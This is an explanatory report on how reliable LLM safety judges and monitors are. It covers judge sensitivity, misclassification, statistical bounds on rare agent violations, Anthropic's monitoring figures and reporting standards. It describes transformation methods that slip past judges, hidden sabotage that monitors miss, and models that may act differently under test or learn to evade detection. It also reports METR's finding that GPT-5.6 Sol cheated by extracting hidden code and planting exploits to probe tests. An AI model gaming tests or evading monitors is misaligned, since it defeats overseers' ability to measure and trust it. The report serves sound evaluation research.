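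Sensitivity also depended heavily on the transformation method. No judge caught more than 14% of the unsafe answers for one acrostic method or more than 26% for the other. These two methods account for about a quarter of all unsafe answers, so they lower every judge's overall sensitivity. Without them, YuFeng-XGuard's sensitivity would be at least 77%. The same judge could therefore have a very different sensitivity on a benchmark with a different mix of methods.

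Experts checked only some of the reference labels. Three strong models, including GPT-5.5, labelled every answer. When they agreed, experts inspected 20% of the answers, and the models' label stood for the rest. When they disagreed, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the label, and experts inspected 40% or 80% of the answers, depending on the kind of disagreement. If the strong models and the tested judges miss the same harm, the judges' true sensitivities are lower than those in the table.

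Some of the measured misses may come from differences in policy. In one example, a model faithfully translated a French sentence that called smoking "one of life's pleasures" and dismissed its dangers. The reference label was "unsafe" because C-SafeQA's policy counts an uncritical translation of harmful content as a violation. YuFeng-XGuard classified the translation as safe, which many people would accept. The judges ran with their own recommended templates, not C-SafeQA's internal policy, so their sensitivity depends on how closely their policies match C-SafeQA's as well as on how well they classify text.

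### Judges that leave a category empty

A judge can also miss harm by putting it in a milder category. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same instructions for sorting answers into four classes: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The answers came from two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, which each responded to 900 prompts that combined 100 harmful requests with nine ways of eliciting an answer. The table shows the share of answers that each judge classed as compliance, and the share that it classed as anything other than a refusal:

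| Judge | Compliance, Qwen answers | Compliance, Gemma answers | Not refused, Qwen answers | Not refused, Gemma answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 54.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
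| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |

As a judge, Llama-3.1-8B labeled none of the Gemma model's answers as compliant. It still agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the answers. The reference judge labeled 71.6% of them as refusals, so a judge that called every answer a refusal would have agreed nearly as often.

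The instructions included the compliance class, but the small judges hardly used it. Of the 128 Gemma answers that Gemini had classed as compliance, Llama-3.1-8B labeled 96 as evasive and 32 as refusals. The instructions defined evasion partly as retreating into fiction or a general overview without harmful detail. Bin Safi suggests that the small judges responded to the fictional or historical style and missed the harmful detail. gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before answering, labeled as many answers as compliance as a much larger model from the same family did, so size alone doesn't explain the fault. The study didn't test whether letting the small judges reason first would fix it.

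Counting how often each judge uses each class can reveal the problem without human labels. Bin Safi's check works as follows:

1. Have several judges classify the same answers, and count the labels in each class.
2. Leave out of the comparison any judge that agrees with the reference judge less often than a constant verdict would.
3. For a class that other judges use for at least 10% of the answers, find the judge with the second-highest count.
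4. Flag any judge whose count is no more than a third of that.

On the Gemma answers, the second-highest compliance count was 164, so the minimum was about 55. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B fell short with counts of 0, 8 and 51, and Llama-3.3-70B passed with 67. Using the second-highest count prevents a single judge that overuses a class from setting the minimum.

The check needs at least two capable judges and can't detect a fault they all share. It compares totals, so two judges could reach the same total by counting different answers. On another set of 900 answers, from a model that complied less often, every judge put fewer than 10% of the answers in the compliance class, and the check returned no result.

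Even the stronger judges may have undercounted compliant answers. Volunteers labelled samples of both sets, and their labels, weighted to represent all the answers, gave compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%. Gemini's rates on the same items were 16.5% and 14.9%. However, the human rates are uncertain by roughly 11 and 15 percentage points, and the volunteers' instructions had six classes instead of four.

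How a class was defined also changed the results. When someone asked how to steal card data, some models explained how to protect it. With a rule that counted such answers as evasions rather than refusals, the share of answers that Claude Opus 5 did not class as refusals rose by 8.9 points, and agreement among three judges on contested answers rose from 49% to 74%. Bin Safi recommends that anyone who reports an attack success rate publish the exact instructions, the counts for every class, and both the compliance and non-refusal rates.

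### Disagreement about what counts as safe

Definitions matter more when a harm isn't obvious. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 queries asking for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 about overt harms such as violence and crime. Six LLM judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it was safe and whether it included enough warnings.

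The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level. The table gives α between the six judges on English answers, with the raw agreement rate in brackets:

| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
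| Helpfulness | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Refusal | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Warnings | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Explanation | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The six judges agreed about the safety of advice no more than chance would predict, but one strict judge could account for most of the disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges called most of it safe. If five judges called every answer safe and the sixth called 80% unsafe, pairs of judges would agree 73% of the time, yet α would be about −0.15. The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether Haiku or the others were right.

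Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each judge's verdict on an answer stayed the same after translation into five other languages. Cohere's Command-A called nearly all advice safe, so its safety verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but its α was 0.09. Haiku's matched only 80.0% of the time, but its α was 0.58 because its verdicts differed between answers and those differences mostly remained after translation. GPT-4o-mini called every piece of advice safe in every language, so its agreement was 100% and its α was undefined.

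Paraphrasing the advice also changed some verdicts. Not every change was a mistake, because some paraphrases were written to make the endorsement stronger or more cautious, and cautious financial advice may be safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed more clearly when it labeled one answer unsafe in Hindi for lack of warnings but safe in English, although the English version had no warnings either.

### Why other studies find high agreement

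Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested 37 general language models with five kinds of prompt on 534 items in eight categories, including harmful behaviour, malicious code and truthfulness. They dropped models that couldn't reliably answer in a readable format or did badly in a first round, which left 12. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Every remaining combination of model and prompt gave consistent verdicts at least 95% of the time over five runs at temperature zero.

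One person wrote all the labels, so the 0.96 measures agreement with that person's reading of the criteria. Only 34 of the items were attempts to get past a model's safeguards. If a judge were right on 33 of those, its true accuracy could be as low as 85%. With the step-by-step prompt, models of up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with these items, returning a readable verdict on only 74% to 85% of them. The average scores give less weight to categories with fewer readable verdicts.

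The share of harmful outputs can't explain the gap between this study and *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because both used roughly balanced samples. But a judge that scores well on a balanced sample may be less precise on real attacks, where harmful outputs are rarer. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 96% has a precision of 96% when half the outputs are harmful, but only 20% when 1% are. StrongREJECT's precision of 22% is therefore compatible with a good validation result on balanced data.

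The style of the outputs probably explains more of the gap. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that small changes to outputs, including changes in style, can raise the share of harmful outputs a judge misses by up to 24 percentage points, even when the outputs remain just as harmful. In preliminary tests, *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) found that none of four judges was reliable on all four benchmarks, though it cites earlier findings that LLM judges can approach human-level agreement on open-ended text. Changes in formatting, wording or length could cause the judges to fail. The C-SafeQA results also point to style, since sensitivity changed with the transformation while the judges and the policy stayed the same.

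Biskupski and Kleber also gave the general models the annotator's criteria. Specialised safety models, whose training builds in definitions of harm, did worse on the same items. All five scored below Qwen2.5-7B on average, although it is a general model of similar size or smaller, and ShieldGemma was close to guessing. However, Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen2.5-7B in four of the six categories Granite was designed for. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* and C-SafeQA were all specialised safety models, so mismatched definitions of harm may have lowered their scores too. Alloula and colleagues found that judges often keep to the policy they learned in training, which suggests that written criteria would only partly solve this.

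The strength of the judge also matters. Bin Safi's comparison isolates this effect best because every judge read the same answers and instructions. Even a strong judge can fail on harder material. GPT-4o came first in Biskupski and Kleber's study but did no better than guessing on the JudgeBench pairs that Tian and colleagues used.

None of these studies ran a frontier model on the outputs that people labelled for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A developer could do this with the five-level scale as the judge's instructions. An accuracy far above 59% would suggest that weak judges or mismatched definitions caused most of the poor results. An accuracy near 59% would suggest that the outputs are hard to judge or the labels are unreliable. To measure missed harm as well, people would have to label a random sample of the outputs that StrongREJECT passed.

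## What a safety claim based on automated judges can support

A developer might want to claim that its AI agent breaks a safety policy in fewer than one in 1,000 transcripts, where a transcript is the record of one conversation or task. A judge can check every transcript, but when violations are this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real violations. The judge's sensitivity is the share of violations that it flags.

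### Counting rare violations

Suppose 100,000 transcripts contain 100 violations, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 80 of the violations and 999 of the 99,900 harmless transcripts, or 1,079 in total. About 7% of the flags are real, and the flagged rate of 1.08% is more than ten times the true violation rate.

The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true rate if the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly:

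corrected rate = (0.01079 − 0.01) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.1%

In practice, the developer has to estimate the false positive rate. If people label 1,000 harmless transcripts, the judge will flag ten of them on average, but it could easily flag eight or twelve. With eight, the corrected rate is 0.35%, and with twelve it is −0.15%. The standard error from this source alone is:

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) / 0.79 = 0.4 percentage points

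This is four times the rate the developer is trying to measure. Having people read the 1,079 flagged transcripts would be better, because it takes about the same amount of work and removes the false positives. They would confirm 80 violations, and dividing 80 by the sensitivity gives an estimate of 100 violations in total. If the developer knows the sensitivity, the standard error is about 11 violations, or 0.011 percentage points.

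The sensitivity is harder to measure because a random sample of 1,000 transcripts contains only one violation on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Testers can instead write violations themselves or provoke the agent into committing them, then count how many the judge catches. If it catches 40 of 50, the standard error of the estimated violation count rises only from 11 to 13. The larger risk is that the testers' violations are easier to spot than natural ones. If the judge caught only 40% of 100 natural violations, people would confirm 40, and the developer, assuming 80%, would report a total of 50.

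Reading some of the unflagged transcripts is a useful but weak check. Only 20 of the 98,921 unflagged transcripts are violations, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain no violations 82% of the time. Finding none in such a sample would still leave a 95% upper confidence bound of almost 300 missed violations.

Adding a second judge allows a rough estimate of how many violations both judges missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first judge finds 80 confirmed violations, the second finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second judge found 60% of the first judge's violations, so its 60 should be about 60% of all violations, which puts the total at about 100. The two lists together contain 92, so both judges missed about 8. This works only if the judges' mistakes are independent. If they tend to catch the same violations, more will be on both lists and the estimated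 total will be too low. With 56 on both lists, for example, it would be 86.

### When people confirm no violations

Suppose instead that the developer draws 3,000 transcripts at random, people read every one that the judge flags, and they confirm no violations. The true rate could still be above zero. If the judge is perfect, the highest rate θ that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves:

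(1 − θ)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The answer is 0.1%, or about 3 divided by the number of transcripts. If the judge has a sensitivity of s, each transcript has a probability of only θs of producing a confirmed violation. The upper bound for n transcripts becomes:

upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × s)

| Sensitivity | Upper bound from 3,000 transcripts | Transcripts needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
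| 80% | 0.125% | 3,750 |
| 25% | 0.40% | 12,000 |
| 5% | 2.0% | 60,000 |
| 0% | None | No number is enough |

The judge's specificity doesn't affect the bound, because people have checked the flags. But reviewers can also miss violations. If they recognise 90% of the violations that the judge flags, the combined sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%, and the bound rises to 0.14%.

A sensitivity of 25% is plausible. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, an education-technology centre at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models on judging whether feedback was valid. They accepted valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, and wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback.

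AICET cut the worst-case error from 14.8% with a majority vote to 2.8% by rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 models rejected it. Suppose each of 14 judges independently catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of harmless transcripts. A majority vote would catch only 1% of the violations, while the four-vote rule would catch 48% and flag 0.2% of the harmless transcripts. Real judges share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but a low threshold makes sense when people will read the flagged transcripts anyway.

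The bound also has to allow for uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity. A judge that catches 16 of 20 known violations could have a true sensitivity as low as 56%. Allowing for this at 95% overall confidence raises the bound for the 3,000 transcripts to 0.22%. If the judge catches 80 of 100, the bound is 0.17%.

A judge has zero sensitivity to violations it can't recognise, such as sabotage hidden in code it doesn't understand, so its results give no useful bound on their rate. An average over a test set can hide this. Suppose 80 of 100 test violations are threats, which the judge always catches, and the other 20 are hidden sabotage, which it never catches. The judge's measured sensitivity is 80%, but if half of the violations in real use are sabotage, its sensitivity there is 50%. The developer therefore needs to measure sensitivity separately for each kind of violation. For sabotage,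 only people who can recognise it can supply a bound. If they read 300 random transcripts and find none, the upper bound on its rate is 1%.

These bounds apply only to transcripts like the ones in the sample. A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, so a bound from a test environment may not hold in ordinary use.

### What Anthropic's monitoring figures can support

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on how it oversees its own AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It analysed more than 1 billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards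 and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those transcripts reached a person.

None of these figures is an error rate, so they don't show how often the agents did something they shouldn't have. If the monitor makes no mistakes, the agents attempted about 21,000 violations in the month, and the monitor stopped all of them. But the block rate would be the same if half the blocks were false alarms and the monitor caught 10% of violations, and then it would have stopped about 10,500 violations and let roughly 95,000 through.

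The 50 weekly human reviews can't separate these cases either, because they cover only the highest-priority flags. They can show whether those flags are correct, but to estimate the rest, people would also need to read random samples of the lower-priority flags and the unflagged transcripts. Anthropic could measure the monitor's sensitivity by planting known violations among the agents' actions.

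Monitoring can still be worthwhile when its error rates are unknown, since each violation it stops is a benefit. The error rates matter when someone cites a low block rate as evidence that the agents are safe.

### A model that cheated on its test

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, found that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating (METR, 2026). In June 2026, it tested the model on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time.

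Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
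|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting a cheating attempt as a success can overstate a model's ability, but counting it as a failure can understate it, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

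METR detected the cheating itself but doesn't specify in its post whether it used people, a model or both. The detector is also an evaluator, with its own error rates. If it misses a cheating attempt, that attempt counts as a success even under METR's usual method, and an interval calculated from the scored runs doesn't account for this error.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR could therefore reach a safety conclusion without a robust result from the main test, but that conclusion depended partly on evidence from the developer.

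METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents during internal use. It reasoned that the same monitoring would probably reveal more serious tendencies. But METR warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

The formula for the upper bound contains the same ambiguity. The number of confirmed violations is proportional to θs, so if that number halves after a round of training, either the violation rate or the judge's sensitivity may have halved. The developer can test the judge again on a new set of known violations, but this will not show which one changed if the trained model now misbehaves in ways that the testers haven't thought of.

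### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Automated judges can also produce the figures that policymakers use to follow the pace of AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. It rates the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

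Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The share of work they rated AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

A constant tendency by the rater to exaggerate Claude's role can't explain most of the rise. In February, the rater placed less than 1% of work at AL4, including any it placed there wrongly. Its false positive rate therefore can't have been much above 1%, unless Claude was already leading far more work than the index recorded. The same rate in August would account for less than one of the 26 percentage points.

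However, the rater's errors could have changed between the two months. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so more tasks were probably near the line between "close direction" and "supervision". If the rater recognised all the real AL4 work but wrongly promoted 10% of the other work to AL4, the true share would be 18%. If it also missed some AL4 work, the true share would be higher. A new version of the rating model could also give higher or lower ratings than the old one, as Sunkavalli found with essay graders. People could check the rise by rating random samples of work from both months without knowing which month each task came from.

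The index also doesn't measure how much faster research is going, because a task that Claude leads may have been minor. METR studied the speed of progress separately, with access to internal data and staff. According to thezvi's commentary on the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

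METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is difficult for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which parts of the argument are missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of those parts. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as the right trade-off.

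### Official and industry guidance

The most direct official guidance on automated judges comes from a network of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) addresses outside organisations that evaluate AI models. It recommends that they:

- validate an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample;
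- check the judge for bias and calibration;
- consider several judges or rubrics, and techniques such as prediction-powered inference;
- keep the judge's logs along with the model version, provider, code version and settings;
- validate any model that scans transcripts for cheating against human labels.

The guidance sets no minimum for sensitivity or for the number of labels. It mainly covers tests of what models can do, and excludes tests of safeguards, of AI agents and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. A claim that an agent rarely breaks its safety policy therefore falls largely outside its scope, although NAAIMES notes that many of the practices also apply to agents.

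When violations are rare, a representative sample contains too few of them to measure the judge's sensitivity, so an evaluator would need a second sample of known violations.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. A companion document proposes a statistical model for the uncertainty in benchmark scores and demonstrates it on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. These tests have fixed correct answers, so the document doesn't address the harder case in which a judge's opinion determines the score. NIST's broader *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was also still a draft when NIST asked for comments on it in August.

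NAAIMES notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the test is supposed to measure, and external validity means that it holds outside the test. A developer would struggle to demonstrate either with a judge whose error rates it hadn't measured, but these requirements don't set an accuracy standard for judges.

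Google has published a three-part method for auditing LLM judges. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, a team should:

1. score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary;
2. compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement;
3. use at least two different models, and have separate evaluators score separate criteria.

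Norman (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgements and found that Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement on MT-Bench. But when violations are rare, κ can be very low even for a useful judge. In the example with 100,000 transcripts, the judge's κ is only 0.13, although it finds 80% of the violations and people have to read only 1% of the transcripts.

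Google's third step can help a team notice when one judge has changed, but the judges may still make the same mistake, as nearly all the LLM judges did on demographic bias in the Rwandan medical study.

### The case for automated judges

The usual alternative to a judge is having people read a small sample, which is often worse when violations are rare. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to read all 100,000. In 90 hours, that person could read the 1,079 transcripts the judge flags and find 80 violations, or read the same number of random transcripts and find about one.

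Automated judges can also be more consistent than people. NAAIMES lists consistency as an advantage when comparing models, since the same judge can apply the same rubric to every model. A tired reviewer who has read 900 harmless transcripts may well miss a violation in the next. Two qualified reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a violation, as Afrasyab's clinicians did about medical replies.

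Asking experts for their overall opinion isn't necessarily better. Anthropic used a survey about model use in its February 2026 risk report as part of its argument about AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR had also had difficulty getting calibrated answers to similar surveys in its earlier research.

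Scale and consistency are good reasons to use automated judges, especially to find violations. A person can confirm a violation by reading the transcript, so the finding doesn't depend on how reliable the judge was. But a claim that violations are rare depends on everything the judge failed to flag, and neither scale nor consistency helps with the kinds of violation that the judge can't detect.

Human reviewers also make mistakes in the labels that a developer uses to validate the judge. The developer can have two reviewers label the same transcripts independently, and can report how often they disagree. If the reviewers and the judge miss the same violations, perhaps because the agent's explanation of its actions is persuasive, the judge's measured sensitivity will be too high.

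### What a report has to disclose

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends that reports based on LLM judges include results for separate parts of the data, tests for known biases, estimates of how far judges share errors, and a record of the procedure. For a claim about rare violations, a reader also needs the counts behind the bound. In the example with 3,000 transcripts, a report that someone else could check would disclose:

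1. **The claim.** With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.22% of the agent's coding sessions in one month broke a written policy, which the report includes. The developer drew the 3,000 sessions at random.
2. **The judge.** The report gives its exact version, instructions, settings and threshold for a flag. It also states whether the developer trained or selected the agent using this judge or a similar one.
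3. **The counts.** The judge flagged 31 transcripts and returned four verdicts that the software couldn't read. People read all 35 and confirmed no violations. Unreadable verdicts can be common: about 9.7% of the outputs in AICET's test were malformed or missing.
4. **The sensitivity for each kind of violation.** The judge caught 16 of 20 known violations. The report explains who made them and lists the kinds that the developer did not test.
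5. **The human labels.** The report describes who the reviewers were, what instructions they had and how often they disagreed. It also gives the number of unflagged transcripts that they read and what they found.
6. **Other reasonable ways to score the data.** If ambiguous cases could count either way, the report gives both results, as METR did for cheating.
7. **Missing evidence.** The report identifies any conclusion that depends on information the developer withheld, and states whether the developer could block or edit an outside evaluator's findings. METR disclosed that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve its post.

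A reader can recalculate the 0.22% bound from the counts in the third and fourth items. A reader who doubts that the 20 known violations resemble real ones can use a lower sensitivity and see how much the bound changes.

Developers often can't publish transcripts because they contain private or commercially sensitive information. An outside evaluator could instead label a random sample of them and publish only the counts. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams and to have them monitor metrics like those it published in September. Publishing the number of violations that a monitor missed in such a sample would reveal little about how the company trains its models.
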